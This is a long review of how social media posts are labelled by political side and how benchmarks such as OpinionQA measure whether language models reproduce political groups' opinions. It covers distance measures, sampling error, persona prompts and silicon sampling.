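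The test also checks only which party is warmer towards someone, so a model can pass it with very inaccurate estimates of how warm each party is. Republicans in the survey gave Anthony Fauci, the government's leading adviser on COVID-19, an average of 58 out of 100, but the Republican model's most likely next word after "Dr. Fauci is a" was "liar". Both models also ranked Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic nomination, among the most popular figures, but Republicans in the survey gave him only 29. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the unrepresentative sample of people on Twitter.

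### What users say about themselves

Reading users' profiles is the closest thing to asking them about their politics. *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017) describes how researchers searched for Twitter profiles that mentioned a party and checked the results by hand. They excluded, for example, a conservative Christian who was "neither a #Democrat nor a #Republican" and a user who hated politicians of both parties. The final set had 426 Democrats and 675 Republicans. People who put a party in their profile are probably more committed to it than most of its voters.

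Some Reddit communities let members choose a "flair", a tag that appears beside their username. In r/PoliticalCompassMemes, the flairs combine a position on economics with one on social questions, such as "libertarian left". *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022) uses 91,000 pairs of usernames and flairs from that community. It warns that people may be mistaken about their own ideology. Some flairs are probably also jokes, since the community is devoted to memes.

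Tests on people who declare their politics can overstate a labelling method's accuracy. *I Won the Election!* (2021) cites an earlier evaluation in which an automatic tool correctly labelled 92% of US senators and 85% of Twitter users who stated their views. In the paper's own test, on 200 users from its more varied data, the tool correctly labelled 80.5%.

### Which community a post appears in

Some of Reddit's communities, called subreddits, are openly aligned with one political side. *When Words Divide* (2026) labels posts and comments in r/democrats and r/liberal as left-leaning and those in r/conservative and r/republican as right-leaning. This method assumes that most participants broadly share their community's politics, and it mislabels those who don't, such as a Democrat who goes to r/conservative to argue.

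Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tried to exclude such visitors by choosing 1,000 users each from r/Conservative and r/democrats whose comments other members consistently upvoted. Five people then read samples of these comments and guessed each user's side. Individually, they agreed with the community label 85% of the time, and their majority vote agreed 92% of the time. This agreement supports the labels, but choosing users by votes also favours those who say what the community wants to hear, and a conservative who often criticises Republicans might not qualify. Lee and colleagues also label users of r/Conservative "Republican", which treats an ideology as a party.

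Even genuine members don't post everything they think. For *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) collected 439 survey responses from members of twelve political subreddits. Participants who believed they were in the minority on a topic kept quiet 72.1% of the time, even though members considered the topics acceptable to discuss. In r/politics, 74.4% of the shared content was liberal, but only 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal. Some of this gap may come from the labels, since Zhao and colleagues classified content by the outlets it linked to. The survey result doesn't depend on those labels, and it suggests that a model trained on a community's posts will underrepresent disagreement within the community.

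### Politicians' posts and the German dataset

Posts by politicians can be labelled with the author's party. These labels are the most certain of all, because a politician's party is public record. However, a politician may disagree with the party on the issue a post discusses, and the party's voters may disagree with both. In a two-party country, the labels also leave out the centre. Volf and Simko's collection includes 100,000 tweets by American politicians, half labelled left and half right.

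For *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026) collected 535,200 political tweets from 597 members of the Bundestag, the German parliament. There are 89,200 from each of six parties, from Die Linke on the left to the AfD on the far right. They acknowledge that they know who wrote each tweet but not what position it takes.

The researchers used the tweets only to test their classifiers, which they had trained on Bundestag speeches and text from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official online voter guide for which parties state whether they agree with a list of proposals. Bundestag stenographers record applause and heckling by party, and the researchers used these reactions to work out which parties approved or disapproved of a statement.

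The speeches and voter guides use formal language, so Schneider and colleagues had Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rephrase each text in the words of a child, a teenager, an adult and an eloquent person, and as a social media post. Each paraphrase kept the label of its original. This expanded the speech data from 32,246 statements to 449,209, and they expanded the voter-guide data the same way.

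The researchers used another language model to measure how similar each paraphrase of the voter guide was to its original. The average score was 0.74 out of a maximum of 1, and they concluded that rewriting had introduced no fundamental bias. This is weak evidence, because such scores depend heavily on the topic of the texts. A paraphrase that turned a demand for a wealth tax into a mild suggestion could still score well. Asking readers from different parties to compare the texts would be a better check.

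The tweets are a fairer test because people wrote them. The best classifier identified the author's party for 86.4% of tweets with at least 100 words. For short tweets, accuracy was between 50% and 65%, still far better than the 17% expected from guessing among six parties. Short tweets matter more in practice, because the American politicians' tweets in Volf and Simko's collection average 18 words.

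Quotations also caused errors. One tweet repeated a claim by Svenja Schulze, a Social Democrat, that a human society requires overcoming male society. The classifier labelled the tweet left-wing, although its author might have been quoting Schulze to object to her claim.

### Readers' judgements and irony

A human reader can often recognise a hostile quotation or a joke. In *From which world is your graph?* (2017), two judges looked at each Twitter user's profile and up to 20 tweets, then decided whether the user would probably vote for Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. The researchers kept only the 45% of users for whom both judges chose the same candidate. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves mostly people whose politics are obvious.

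*Engaging Politically Diverse Audiences on Social Media* (2021) describes a survey in which 50 liberals and 50 conservatives responded to each sampled tweet. The survey relied on evidence that the political news people say they would share matches what they do share. This kind of label measures which side a tweet appeals to, which may differ from its author's side. For example, a conservative's criticism of Trump might appeal mainly to liberals.

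In newer datasets, a language model usually assigns the labels. *PolitiSky24* (Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents 16,044 labels for users' attitudes towards Trump and Kamala Harris on Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter. For each user and candidate, a search program finds the five posts that seem most supportive and the five that seem most opposed. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, then uses these posts to label the user's attitude as "favor", "against" or "neither".

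Rostami and colleagues compared these answers with labels from three experts. DeepSeek was right 81% of the time overall, but only 67% when the correct answer was "neither". It mistook 19% of these neutral cases for support, typically because a user had passed on good news about a candidate without comment. Faulty reasoning, especially about sarcasm and irony, caused about a third of all its errors. Some cases were hard for anyone to classify, such as a user who planned to vote for Harris but hated her. DeepSeek labelled this case as support, while the experts labelled it "neither".

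For the dataset behind *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5-4B each predict whether the author of a Reddit post is liberal, centrist or conservative, and the researchers discard the post if the predictions differ. As with the two human judges, this favours obvious cases, and it can't filter out posts that both models mislabel in the same way.

### Labels for more than two sides

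CommunityLM uses only two political categories, which it lists as a limitation. A method with no centre category may label moderates as left or right. *Characterizing Online Engagement with Disinformation and Conspiracies* (2021) labelled 92% of 1.2 million Twitter accounts as left or right, and a manual check found centrists among the mislabelled accounts.

One solution is a continuous scale. Ameen and Healey (2026), in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*, scored about 1.3 million posts from Bluesky and Truth Social, Trump's social network. They converted each post to a vector x, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar posts into 36 clusters. Some posts linked to news outlets with AllSides ratings, and the average of these ratings gave each cluster its leaning. If L is the centre of a left-leaning cluster and R the centre of a right-leaning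 one, a post's score is its position along the line between them:

score(x) = x · (R − L) / ‖R − L‖

A higher score means the post lies further towards the right-leaning cluster. The posts contained only about 56,000 links to rated outlets, so most posts got a score because they resembled other posts. The scores correlate with outlet ratings that the researchers had held back, but they merge economic and social questions, as any left–right scale does.

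Political compass flairs label economic and social views separately. *Navigating Multidimensional Ideologies with Reddit's Political Compass* (2024) uses flairs with three economic positions (left, centre and right) and three social ones (libertarian, centre and authoritarian). The nine possible combinations can distinguish a libertarian who wants free markets from an authoritarian who also wants them.

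The German party labels separate six groups, even when two of them take the same position. Schneider and colleagues give the example of sending arms to a country under attack, which Die Linke might oppose for pacifist reasons and the AfD for nationalist ones.

Memes have some of the most varied labels. *ArPoMeme* (2026) sorts Arabic political memes into several ideological categories. *IRON-Meme* (2026) has about 40 identity labels, including "Libertarian", "Politically disillusioned" and "Nuclear energy advocate", but its instructions group smaller movements under broad labels, so communists and anarchists both become "Left wing" or "Anticapitalist".

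Labels for factions within a party are rarer. In *Polarization, Partisanship and Junk News Consumption over Social Media in the US*, Narayanan, Kollanyi and colleagues (2018) divided a network of Twitter accounts into broad groups and smaller segments, such as "Resist – Progressive" and "Trump Supporters MAGA". Those segments are now eight years old and describe networks of accounts, so they are a poor substitute for survey groups such as moderate Democrats, whose members have stated both their party and their ideology.

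### Who writes the posts

Even if every label were correct, a collection of posts would not represent a group's members equally. Suppose a party has 100 supporters on a platform. Sixty are moderates who each post once a week, and the other forty each post five times a week. The moderates are 60% of the group but write only 60 of its 260 weekly posts, or 23%. A model that learned the group's opinions from these posts would mostly learn those of the other forty.

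Taking one post from each person restores the moderates' share to 60%, but only if everybody posts. If half of the moderates never post, the sample contains 30 moderates and 40 others, so the moderates' share is 43%. Researchers cannot learn what the 30 silent moderates think by weighting the posts, so they need a survey.

Real posting is often more uneven than this. VentureBeat (2020) reported Pew's finding that 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 92% of all tweets by American adults, while the median user tweeted once a month. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used ANES surveys to show that people who felt much warmer towards one party than the other posted most about politics on Facebook and Twitter (now X), while those with mixed feelings posted least.

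Readers who volunteer their judgements can be just as unrepresentative. Volunteers on X rate Community Notes, which add context to posts. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that the most active raters tend to be the most polarised.

The balance between the parties can also change quickly. Törnberg estimates that in 2020, Democratic voters' share of Twitter posts was about 45 percentage points higher than Republican voters' share. By 2024 Republicans had a small lead, although slightly more of the platform's users were still Democrats. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (EBanks and Jain, 2026) still proposes CommunityLM as a way to map partisan views across the United States. This would require new tweets and probably new thresholds for the follow labels.

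### Bots and false identities

Most labelling rules apply to automated accounts as well as people. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) labels both bots and humans on Twitter as liberal or conservative based on the news outlets they link to. This is useful for studying bots, but in training data it would count a bot as a liberal or conservative voter.

*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) uses a text classifier to label these accounts by political leaning. Each post counts as −1 (left), 0 (centre) or +1 (right), and the account's label depends on the average. Only an average of exactly zero counts as centre, so an account with one right-leaning post and a hundred neutral ones is labelled right-leaning. This method labels 2,980 accounts as right-leaning, 1,180 as left-leaning and 279 as centre.

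Removing duplicates gets rid of some automated posts. Ameen and Healey removed 8.8% of posts on Truth Social and 2.5% on Bluesky because they were near-copies of other posts. This method would not catch a bot that uses a language model to word each post differently.

### Consent, deleted posts and access

People who post in public have not necessarily agreed to appear in a dataset of political views. Rostami and colleagues used only public posts and Bluesky's official tools, but they warn that others could use their labels to profile or harass people. Leaving out political posts would not fully protect users. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o Reddit comments from communities that weren't about politics. When they relied on its most confident predictions for each user, it scored 0.80 at telling Republicans from Democrats, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

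*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* limits this risk by releasing only post IDs and labels. Others then have to download the text from Reddit, and they can't get posts that have since been deleted. This respects people's decisions to delete their posts, but each new download may be smaller than the last. The losses could also distort the data if people on one political side delete more posts. Deleting a post doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

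Platforms have also made posts harder to collect. Reddit stopped supporting large-scale downloads in 2023, so the data for *When Words Divide* end that year. Restrictions on Twitter's data were one reason Rostami and colleagues turned to Bluesky, which is far more open. But Bluesky's users are mostly on the left. Ameen and Healey note that 87.6% of the users experts labelled for PolitiSky24 opposed Trump and 8.8% supported him.

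## How is a model's match to a political group's opinions measured?

Posts and articles overrepresent the people who write most, so researchers usually use opinion polls to learn what a whole group thinks. A survey benchmark puts a poll's questions to a language model and compares its answers with those of the poll respondents. The result depends on how researchers get a distribution of answers from the model, how they measure its distance from the human distribution, and how they average over questions and groups. Changing any of these methods can change which group the model seems to resemble.

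### OpinionQA

The best-known benchmark of this kind is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, race, privacy and trust in science. Pew recruits its panel of about 10,000 Americans from randomly chosen addresses, and between 2,500 and 10,200 of them answered each survey. Panel members also state their party, ideology, age, religion and eight other attributes, which define 60 groups such as Republicans, moderates and people aged 65 or over.

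One question asks how much people worry about being the victim of a mass shooting. The prompt gives the model the question and its options, labelled A ("Worry a lot"), B ("Worry a little"), C ("Do not worry at all") and D ("Refused"). The researchers read the probability the model gives to each letter as its next token, drop the refusal, and rescale the other three to add up to one. If A has a probability of 0.30, B 0.15 and C 0.05, the model's distribution is 60%, 30% and 10%.

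Rescaling hides the fact that half of the model's probability in this example was on other tokens. Santurkar and colleagues found that the models put, on average, at least 30% of their probability on the answer options. The human distribution is simpler to obtain. It is the share of a group's members who chose each option, adjusted with Pew's survey weights.

### Three measures of distance

The simplest way to compare a human distribution P with a model's distribution Q is total variation distance:

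TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

One measure of the match is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the model's distribution of answers equal to the group's. A value of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means the two distributions have no answer in common.

Jensen–Shannon distance compares both distributions with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q):

JS distance = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y))

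The quantity under the root is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Some papers report the divergence and others report its square root, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. With base-2 logarithms, both range from 0 to 1. KL alone can be infinite when a model gives no probability to an answer that some people chose. Comparing each distribution with the midpoint avoids this.

Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the answers. It multiplies each share of answers that must move by the number of steps it moves along the scale, and takes the smallest possible total. Suppose 40% of a group strongly support a policy, and 20% each somewhat support, somewhat oppose and strongly oppose it. Two models both put strong support at 20%. Model A adds the other 20% to "somewhat support", one step away, so its distance from the group is 0.2. Model B adds it to "strongly oppose", three steps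 away, so its distance is 0.6.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 | ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Wasserstein | 0.2 × 1 step = 0.2 | 0.2 × 3 steps = 0.6 |
| OpinionQA score | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Only Wasserstein distance (WD) reflects the fact that model B represents strong supporters as strong opponents, which is why Santurkar and colleagues chose it. Their score for a question with N options is 1 − WD/(N − 1), where a score of 1 is a perfect match. They average this score over all the questions.

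The order of the answer options matters when they form a scale, as most of Pew's do. With only two options, order makes no difference because Wasserstein distance equals total variation. When the options are separate reasons or priorities, Wasserstein distance would impose an order that doesn't exist. Even on a true scale, it treats every step as equal, so moving from "somewhat support" to "somewhat oppose" counts the same as moving from "strongly support" to "somewhat support", although only the first move crosses from support to opposition.

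The scores also overstate how closely a model matches a group. A model that gives every option on a scale the same probability always scores at least 0.5, even if everyone in the group chose the same extreme answer.

### Which groups the models resembled

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs without naming any group in the prompt. Two OpenAI models of about the same size illustrate their findings: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, a 2022 assistant trained with human feedback.

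| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model matched moderates best, and the assistant matched liberals best. This is the usual evidence that human feedback moved models to the left. But the assistant matched all five groups, including liberals, less well than the base model did. The drop was smallest for liberals and the very liberal.

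The scores fell largely because text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option. If 60% of a group say yes, a model that always says yes is 0.4 away from them, while one that is split evenly is only 0.1 away, so the overconfident model scores worse even though it has the majority right. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the models with only each group's most common answers, text-davinci-003 matched those of liberals and moderates well. It gave the typical liberal answer but didn't reflect how often liberals disagree with it.

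All nine models poorly matched the opinions of some groups, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the opinions of the American public as a whole than any model was. The models' political lean also varied by subject. For example, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans on a slightly different set of the questions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released more than two years earlier, scored 0.718 and 0.679, so by this measure the newer model is no closer to either party.

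### GlobalOpinionQA

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a cross-country counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, an academic project that covers dozens of countries. Its score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) keeps this measure on the grounds that the answer options generally have no order, though one question has an ordered scale from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly".

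Durmus and colleagues tested one model, an Anthropic assistant, and found that its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model was also overconfident. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The benchmark uses one distribution of answers per country, so it can't show whether a model resembles one party's supporters more than another's.

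### The case against survey scores

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that these scores reflect the groups more than the models. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models' answers were about equally spread out on both questions, so the content of the question hardly affected the spread.

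The labelling did affect the answers, as all the models favoured or avoided the option labelled "A" to some extent. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the options and averaged the results, the base models gave every option nearly the same probability. The assistants' results varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

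A model that splits its answers evenly will seem to resemble whichever group is most divided. It is 0.05 away from a group that splits 55 to 45 and 0.40 away from one that splits 90 to 10, even though its answers are not based on either group's opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the OpinionQA surveys. Base models had seemed to best represent moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics, and these groups' answers were the closest to an even split. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people were the furthest from an even split in their categories.

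Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in a different order and got similar results. This is a good check for a bias towards the letter A, but it doesn't answer this objection, because shuffling makes a model's answers more even.

The objection explains the base models' results better than those of text-davinci-003, whose answers were far from even. It also applies to newer methods. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked OLMo 3.1, an open model, to estimate the percentage of people choosing each answer to World Values Survey questions, without naming a country. The estimates matched Mongolia second-best out of 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options. A benchmark should therefore report what an even split would score for each group, and count only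 a model's improvement over that score.

### Token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages

OpinionQA calculates a model's distribution of answers from its token probabilities. Researchers can also sample answers by asking the same question many times or having the model write a long list of answers in one reply. Or they can ask the model to state what percentage of a group would choose each option.

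Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared these methods in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They used 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read each of a set of books. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats, and some also included the group's answers to five similar questions. For the sampling method, the model wrote a string of 30 answers, which might begin "ABBBA". The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's real answers, so lower is better.

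| Model | Token probabilities | 30 sampled answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus (2024) | not tested | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Token probabilities did worse than an even split over the options, which would get 0.363. A simpler test suggests this is because models don't reliably choose their next token in proportion to a probability, even when the prompt states it. Meister and colleagues told models the exact bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from that bias, but the models came close when they wrote out 30 flips or stated a percentage.

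Part of the gap between sampled answers and stated percentages is due to chance, because 30 answers drawn at random from the group's true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. Writing 30 answers in one reply also differs from asking the model 30 times, because the model can adjust later answers to balance earlier ones.

Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess the percentages. On the American opinion questions and the books, people's guesses were off by 0.250 and GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.204. Doing better than people is a weak test, because people are known to misjudge what supporters of the other party think.

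Later studies mostly agree that general-purpose models describe a group better than they imitate its members. *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds this for most general-purpose models on nine tasks, but finds the reverse for models trained to imitate people in experiments. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when its answers were sampled and last when it was asked to state percentages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) follows Meister and colleagues and uses stated percentages throughout.

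Even when a model accurately states what percentage of a group would choose each option, those percentages may be a poor guide to how the model will answer. Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked three open models to predict the answers of national groups. On 37% of the World Values Survey questions, the option with the highest stated percentage wasn't the one the model was most likely to choose, as measured by its token probabilities. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the group's most common answer. Stated percentages scored higher because they were spread across the options more like people's answers, while token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options.

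One proposal is to use a weighted mixture of the two distributions. Across six models, this raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 72% to 96%, but also raised the total variation distance from people's answers from 0.29 to 0.34. The mixture is a compromise for scoring, and the model will not give users answers in those proportions.

The right method depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can estimate what Republicans think, researchers can ask it to state the percentage who hold each opinion. To test whether it can stand in for Republican respondents, they need to sample its answers as one simulated person at a time. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) uses separate prompts for these two tasks. To find out which opinions chatbot users encounter, researchers should sample replies to the kinds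 of questions users ask, because a model may answer an open question differently from a multiple-choice one.

### How a good average can hide errors

Total variation distance shows how large the hidden errors are when a model swaps two equal groups, as in the 80% and 20% example from Wu and Bodhwani. The national distance is 0, but within each group it is

½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6

The errors cancel because one group's is +60 points and the other's −60. Only a separate score for each group reveals them.

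A model's predictions can also be close to a group's answers overall but miss an opinion that some members hold. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, even though the model leaves out an answer that one person in ten chose. A model that predicts 60%, 30% and 10% has the same distance but includes all three answers. Jensen–Shannon distance distinguishes the two models, at 0.24 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Researchers who use total variation should also list the answers that a model leaves out.

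Distance scores for individual groups can miss changes in the differences between groups. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure how far each country's answers lie from the average of all the countries, then divide the model's figure by the human one. A result below 100% means the model flattens the differences between countries, and one above 100% means it caricatures them. To test the measure, they took real answers to the World Values Survey and moved each country 20% of the way towards the average. This removed 38% of the divergence between countries, but an ordinary distance score would barely change, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence it caused was only 0.5% of what language models typically show.

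The method of simulating respondents that most often had the best distance scores also shrank the differences between countries the most, keeping between 14% and 59% of the divergence. The same calculation would work for parties, but it would give a score of 100% to the reversed groups described above, because they are exactly as far apart as the real ones. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot detect groups that have swapped places.

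One measure is whether a model correctly predicts the direction in which a group differs from the national result. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave models the national result for a question and asked for a group's result. In 382 of 400 pairs of a group and a question, the group's actual result differed from the national figure by more than chance would explain. For these pairs, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 adjusted the national figure in the right direction 79% to 83% of the time, counting an unchanged figure as half right. A competing model sold by Imam's company scored 84%.

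Imam also reports that the national figure differed from the groups' answers by an average of 0.072 across all the opinion surveys in the test. The Claude models' error on the 400 pairs was about 0.061, so they were only slightly more accurate than using the national figure for every group. Without this comparison, 0.061 would look impressive next to the 0.23 that Meister and colleagues found.

The choice of questions also affects what a test can detect. The 100 OpinionQA questions in that test came from a set on which groups often disagree. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) likewise tests models on the 160 of 231 questions with the largest total variation distance between Democrats and Republicans. Such questions are good for detecting flattening, but they can't show whether a model produces disagreement where the parties agree.

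Comparing only majority answers exaggerates differences further. If one party splits 55 to 45 on a question and the other splits 45 to 55, their majorities disagree but their distributions are only 0.1 apart. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses majority answers as its reference and warns of this effect.

### Sampling error in small groups

The human side of the comparison is an estimate too. If a share p of n randomly chosen respondents give an answer, its standard error is

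√( p(1 − p) / n )

If 60% of 50 respondents agree, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so the poll is too small to establish that a majority agrees. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 1.5 points.

Sampling noise makes models look worse on small groups. Even a model that gave the true share would differ from a poll of 50 people by about 5.5 points on average. If a benchmark finds a larger error for Mormons than for Protestants, some of the gap may exist only because the survey reached fewer Mormons.

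Small samples also limit which differences between groups a benchmark can test. Under Imam's rule, a group of 50 must differ from a national figure of 60% by almost 14 points to count as different. Many real differences between factions of one party are smaller than that. Researchers can combine surveys or merge similar groups to get larger samples, but merging groups averages together opinions that they wanted to keep separate.

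### Averaging over groups, weights and overlaps

Suppose a benchmark has 900 answers from one group and 100 from another, and a model's error is 0.05 for the large group and 0.30 for the small one. The micro-average, which weights every answer equally, is 0.075. The macro-average, which weights both groups equally, is 0.175, and the worst-group score is 0.30.

A micro-average suits a claim about the whole population if the sample has the same mix of groups as the population. Macro-averages and worst-group scores are better for a claim that a model represents every group. The worst-group score is the most affected by sampling error, since the group with the fewest respondents can score lowest by chance.

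An average error can hide differences between groups, as Simmons and Savinov (2024) found in *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*. They had GPT-3.5 predict how warmly Americans felt towards groups such as Muslims and liberals. Adding more of a demographic group's known ratings to the prompt reduced the average error. But after about six ratings, adding more increased the error for Black Americans while still reducing it for white Americans.

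Survey weights correct for groups that a poll underrepresents; if it reached too few young people, for example, each young respondent counts more heavily. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which tests models on Asian public opinion, uses these weights to calculate its distributions of human answers, as does OpinionQA. Weighting may make little difference, since applying the World Values Survey's weights changed the divergence between countries by less than 1% when Chae and colleagues tried it.

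Weighting also makes estimates less precise. If half of a group's 50 respondents count three times as much as the rest, the standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 40. The standard error of a 60% share then rises from 6.9 to 7.7 percentage points.

OpinionQA's 60 groups overlap. A Republican widow aged 70 belongs to one group for each of the 12 attributes, so an average over all 60 counts her answers many times. The groups' results can be combined into a national figure only if the groups all come from one attribute.

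A model can match the opinions of Democrats overall and young people overall without matching those of young Democrats. Suppose four groups of equal size are asked about a policy, and it is supported by 80% of young Democrats, 40% of older Democrats, 40% of young Republicans and 80% of older Republicans. Support is then 60% in each party and each age group. A model that swaps the 80% and 40% figures would still get those averages right, but it would be wrong by 40 points for each of the four groups.

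The same label can also refer to different people. Pew asks Americans whether they are liberal, moderate or conservative. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) takes its groups from the World Values Survey, where people place themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). The paper counts 1 to 3 as liberal and 8 to 10 as conservative, and leaves out everyone from 4 to 7, which makes the two groups look further apart.

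### Surveys that go out of date

All the human answers in OpinionQA are from 2017 to 2021. Some of its questions concern COVID-19 restrictions or what has changed since Donald Trump was elected, which then meant in 2016. If Republicans' views have changed since the surveys, a model that has learned their current views will lose points for it. The World Values Survey publishes a new wave only every five to ten years.

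Results from older surveys are also more likely to be in a model's training data. Pew publishes its findings online, so a model may score well because it memorized a published table. New polls reduce this risk, but many repeat old questions. Imam tested a model built by Imam's company on surveys conducted after its base model's release, but 85% of the test items repeated an earlier question. The company's model had an average error of 0.046. A calculation that used no language model, and only added each group's previous gap from the national figure to the new national figure, had an error of 0.041.

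## Does naming a group in the prompt reproduce what its members think?

The easiest way to make a language model represent a political group is to name the group in the prompt. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as a moderate Republican aged 60. This requires no extra training, and switching groups means changing only a few words. Models given persona prompts can accurately predict well-known partisan choices. They are much worse at reproducing disagreement within a group, and they can make groups look further apart, or more alike, than they are.

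### The case for persona prompts

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argued that a language model has learned many groups' patterns of opinion rather than a single political bias, and that a description of a person can bring out the matching pattern. They tested this on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

Their method, silicon sampling, begins with a real survey. Researchers turn each respondent's traits into a short first-person description, or backstory, and have the model complete an answer as that person. For a vote V and backstories B, the estimated result is

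P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories.

The survey supplies P(B), the share of people with each backstory, which corrects for the unrepresentative mix of people who write on the internet. The model supplies P(V | B), how such a person votes. A representative set of backstories doesn't correct the model's errors in P(V | B).

Argyle and colleagues took their backstories from ANES respondents in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The backstories included race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and interest in politics. GPT-3 then completed sentences such as "In 2016, I voted for". If it gave the Republican a probability above 50%, the researchers counted a Republican vote. The table shows how often the predicted vote matched the respondent's reported vote.

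| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Moderates | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have memorised the 2020 result. But the backstories stated each person's party, and a rule that everyone votes for their own party would also predict strong partisans' votes very well. For independents in 2020, GPT-3 did little better than guessing, which is right half the time with two candidates. Argyle and colleagues reply that independents are hard for anyone to predict. That is true, but they are also the voters a simulation could tell researchers something new about.

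In another test, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Judges found GPT-3's lists about as believable as the human ones, attributing 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human lists to people. They were slightly worse at identifying the politics of GPT-3's supposed writers, guessing correctly for 52.8% of its lists and 60.1% of the human lists. Random guessing among Republican, Democrat and independent would be correct 33% of the time.

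Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, set a harder task by leaving out party and ideology. They described 3,880 Czech survey respondents to four OpenAI models using ten traits, such as age, education, district and interest in politics. The models estimated each person's chance of voting in the 2021 parliamentary election and of choosing each party. The researchers multiplied these two probabilities and added up the results for each party, so a person who was certain to vote and had a 30% chance of choosing a party added 0.3 of a vote to its total. This keeps minority choices that would be lost if the models had to pick a single answer for each person.

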